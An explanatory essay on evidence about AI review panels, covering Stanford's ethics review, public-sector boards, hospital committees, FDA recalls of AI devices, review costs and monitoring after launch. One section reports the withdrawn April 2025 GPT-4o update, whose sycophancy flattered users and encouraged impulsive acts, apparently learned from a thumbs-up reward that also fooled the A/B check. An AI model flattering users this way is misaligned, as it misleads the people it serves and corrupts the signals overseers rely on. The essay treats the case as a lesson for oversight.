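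Comparing the years before and after a committee starts work gives weaker evidence. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that such comparisons can't separate a prediction model's effect from trends already under way, and they can't isolate a committee's effect either. For example, sepsis deaths might fall after a hospital sets up a committee because doctors have also changed how they treat sepsis.

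The main obstacle to testing whether review prevents harm is the number of systems a trial would need. If 5% of systems cause serious harm after a brief check and 2.5% do after a full review, a trial needs about 900 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single hospital committee reviews far fewer, so many hospitals would have to run the trial together.

One hospital could run smaller tests. It could keep a refused prediction tool in silent mode for six months and see whether the panel's fears were justified. It could also slip a few proposals with known flaws into the panel's workload and count how many the panel catches. A panel that misses most of them is unlikely to prevent much harm to patients, although neither test measures that harm.

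### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of an AI review panel. The most detailed direct evidence comes from Stanford's Ethics and Society Review of grant proposals, which happens at an earlier stage than deployment review.

In its first year, the panel asked the teams behind all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, according to Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals. On 26 of the 35 small grants, panel members raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

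Some teams made specific promises. One was building AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which employers could use to spy on staff. It promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, though that promise won't bind a company that later copies the technology.

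The interviews suggest a smaller effect on project design than the survey's 58% figure does. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change, and two of those described significant ones. One engineering team was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others expected the review to shape their work later. Five saw no effect, and one said the comments came too late because the team had already collected its data.

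Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They didn't measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because of the review, who may therefore have been unusually interested in ethics. The survey got no response from a third of the projects, and nobody measured whether the projects went on to do less harm. The panel planned to use annual grant reports to check on projects again, and a count of kept and broken promises would be better evidence than researchers' opinions.

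By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was identified as a risk in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers realised that their tool for predicting the toxicity of new chemicals could help someone design poisons. They found existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for more help, which led the panel to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review clearly changed what people did in this case, but it is not known whether it prevented a poisoning.

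### Evidence from public bodies and hospitals

*Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) combined 21 studies of how public bodies try to use AI responsibly. It used realist synthesis, a method for working out why the same measure succeeds in one place and fails in another. It identified 75 measures, including audits, ethics boards and staff training. The most common intended result was greater openness, recorded 26 times, and the most common unintended result was a failure of accountability, recorded 28 times.

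One measure could have both good and bad results, and the original studies often defined neither clearly, so those counts aren't success rates. The comparisons between similar measures are more useful. The ethics board of AuroraAI, a Finnish public-service programme, brought together different kinds of experts and supported the use of anonymised data, but it started too late to have much influence. Other boards lacked the power to put their advice into practice. Impact assessments improved openness and privacy while teams were designing a system, but the gains faded once organisations cared more about the paperwork than about acting on it.

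This suggests that a panel needs authority and someone to follow up its advice. But nine of the 21 studies came from Scandinavia, and most were small case studies. Gagua and colleagues searched for them in March 2024, before much had been published on generative AI. They offer their explanations as plausible and don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

Hospital committees have published their procedures more readily than their results. Loufek and colleagues' article on the Mayo Clinic's board gives its totals with question marks: over "300?" requests and over "150?" reviews, about "15?" per cent of them full reviews. It reports no refusals and no harm found before or after launch. No evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a hospital committee's approval rate and speed with the problems it caught or missed. UW Health's older count of ten deployments and one refusal is still among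 the clearest published results.

*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, a Romanian study, checked whether nurses followed the hospital's procedure for an AI warning system. On wards with none of four governance measures, 22.2% did, compared with 83.3% on wards with all four. After adjustment for other differences, each extra measure was associated with 32% higher odds of following the procedure, but the plausible range ran from 23% lower to 124% higher. The apparent benefit could therefore be due to chance, and following the procedure doesn't guarantee that patients do better.

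The case for having some review is easier to make. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Epic's first sepsis model came into wide use before anyone independent had evaluated it. About 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't work out the overall error rate. A committee with data on thousands of patients could have, but one that read only the vendor's figures would probably have approved the model.

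### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's review missed a model's sycophancy. Before a launch, the company ran automated tests and had experienced staff try the model in what it calls "vibe checks". It then ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

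Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but no pre-launch test measured it. OpenAI relied on the model's good test scores and launched it despite the testers' vague unease. Willison (2025), a blogger who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was putting the test scores ahead of the testers' judgement.

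The good scores were also not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well on both, so the test could show that users liked the model but not whether flattery was the reason.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

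OpenAI then promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

The weight a tester's hunch deserves depends on how often such hunches are wrong. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Then only about one in six of the updates that worry them is bad. Permanently blocking all of those updates would waste a lot of good work, but a few days of extra testing would be a small burden, since OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in almost a year.

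The review missed a serious problem, but the episode doesn't show how often that happens, because OpenAI hasn't said how many bad updates the same checks had stopped.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices allow a broader comparison, because the FDA publishes both the evidence behind a device and any later recall. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. The maker has to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which doesn't require a new trial on patients. Even when approved AI devices had a clinical study, only 2% of those studies were randomised trials, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

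*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 cleared devices and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled, many more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. The most common cause was wrong diagnoses or measurements. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.7, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

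The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" these figures. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a separate analysis of 903 devices.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

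The raw figures agree with the earlier study, since devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. But the difference shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty around each estimate was much larger than the gap between them.

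Hardware may explain part of the original link. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment but 2.1% of the software-only devices, and Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference. They found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, though large companies may also sell more units and have more customers to report faults.

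Clinical validation is therefore associated with fewer recalls, but it isn't clear how much of the difference validation causes. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Some only correct a label or fix a minor fault, and a dangerous error that nobody notices doesn't lead to a recall. Still, a hospital panel has good reason to ask for a clinical study, because FDA clearance alone doesn't mean anyone has tested the device on patients.

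### What review costs

Delay is the easiest drawback of review to measure, and hospital reviews take from half an hour to more than a year. The harm from waiting depends on how good the tool is. In preliminary results from a trial of CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' records, deaths fell by 35.6%. If a group of wards would otherwise have 20 deaths a month, a tool that effective would prevent about seven of them, so a year's delay would lead to about 85 preventable deaths. Delaying a tool like Epic's first sepsis model would do far less harm. Panels could therefore review the tools with the best trial evidence first.

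Nobody seems to have counted the useful systems that panels refuse. Outright refusals are rare where figures exist. Stanford refused none of its first 41 proposals, and UW Health refused one. More useful systems may be lost because people never apply when the process looks too slow, and no committee's records include those people.

Review can also lead staff to use AI tools that no panel has approved. The Romanian audit checked whether nurses avoided such tools and found differences between clinical areas, which suggests that some nurses were using them. If approval takes months, staff may turn to public chatbots they can open in a minute, so a strict process may leave the riskiest uses unsupervised.

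Legitimately relabelling a project can have a similar effect. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital where the ethics committee classified a generative AI project as a "practice study", which allowed the hospital to use the tool in live care without a formal trial protocol. Medical leaders still had to authorise the tool, and clinicians saw a one-hour demonstration before launch. Those steps may have been enough for an optional tool, but the classification determined how much evidence was required.

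Review can become a formality when a panel has too many proposals. A panel with 20 hours a month can spend four hours on each of five proposals, but only half an hour on each of 40. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, David Magnus, a co-founder of the Stanford review, said its biggest challenge was scaling up. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* reports a related complaint from some clinicians who tried AI scribes in hospital trials, who said the decision came before they had time to assess the tools properly.

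Forms can encourage formulaic answers. The first applicants to Stanford's review panel often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The panel responded by requiring applicants to say what they would do about each risk, which is harder to do with a stock phrase. Even so, one researcher worried that the statements would become "template-y".

### After approval

Even a careful review can't anticipate everything, so much of the protection has to come after deployment. Some organisations have been slow to provide it. *State of the AI* describes a radiology programme that began developing and deploying its own algorithms in 2019 but started monitoring them in earnest only in spring 2024. The programme then wrote a plan for each algorithm, covering its performance and the ways it could cause harm.

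Models can get worse even when no one alters them, because patients, equipment and working habits change. One study tested 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields and found that performance declined in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI*, which cites the study, cautions that this figure isn't an estimate for pathology tools. It advises departments to set warning and stop thresholds in advance and to plan how to return to an earlier version.

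Alarm thresholds work poorly when there are few cases. Suppose a tool's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. A hospital that has 100 cases a month and raises an alarm at six or more errors has only a 21% chance of an alarm each month, so it would take almost five months on average to notice. With 1,000 cases a month and an alarm at 30 errors, the chance of noticing in the first month is about 96%. Small hospitals would do better to combine their data, and every hospital needs a way to find out which of the tool's answers were wrong.

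A monitoring plan also has to include a response to bad results. Researchers in Oman are planning a tool to predict whether children with diabetes will keep wearing their glucose monitors. Under the plan in *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a monitoring committee will compare results by sex, age, region and type of insulin treatment every six months during the pilot. If the tool does meaningfully worse for one group, the researchers will stop using its predictions for that group while they recalibrate it. Any wider use will need new ethics approval and a written procedure for withdrawing the tool.

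Lee and colleagues suggest that device clearances expire on a set date unless the maker supplies confirming data. In Ren and colleagues' data, half of the recalled devices had been on the market for more than 15 months and a quarter for more than three years. A renewal after one year would therefore catch some early failures, but catching later problems would require further renewals or continuous monitoring.

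A panel that approves each change to a system separately can miss a fault that the changes cause together, so the final check has to cover the version that users will get. The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

People sometimes start using an unchanged system in new ways. After the reversal, OpenAI said that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much of a year earlier. A review based on the original use would have given too little weight to flattery. For social programmes, *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations* recommends that advisory committees keep meeting after launch, because conditions change and some harms appear only once a programme has begun. For a chatbot, a panel could ask for a regular sample of what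 people use it for, with personal details removed, and reopen the case when a sensitive use becomes common.
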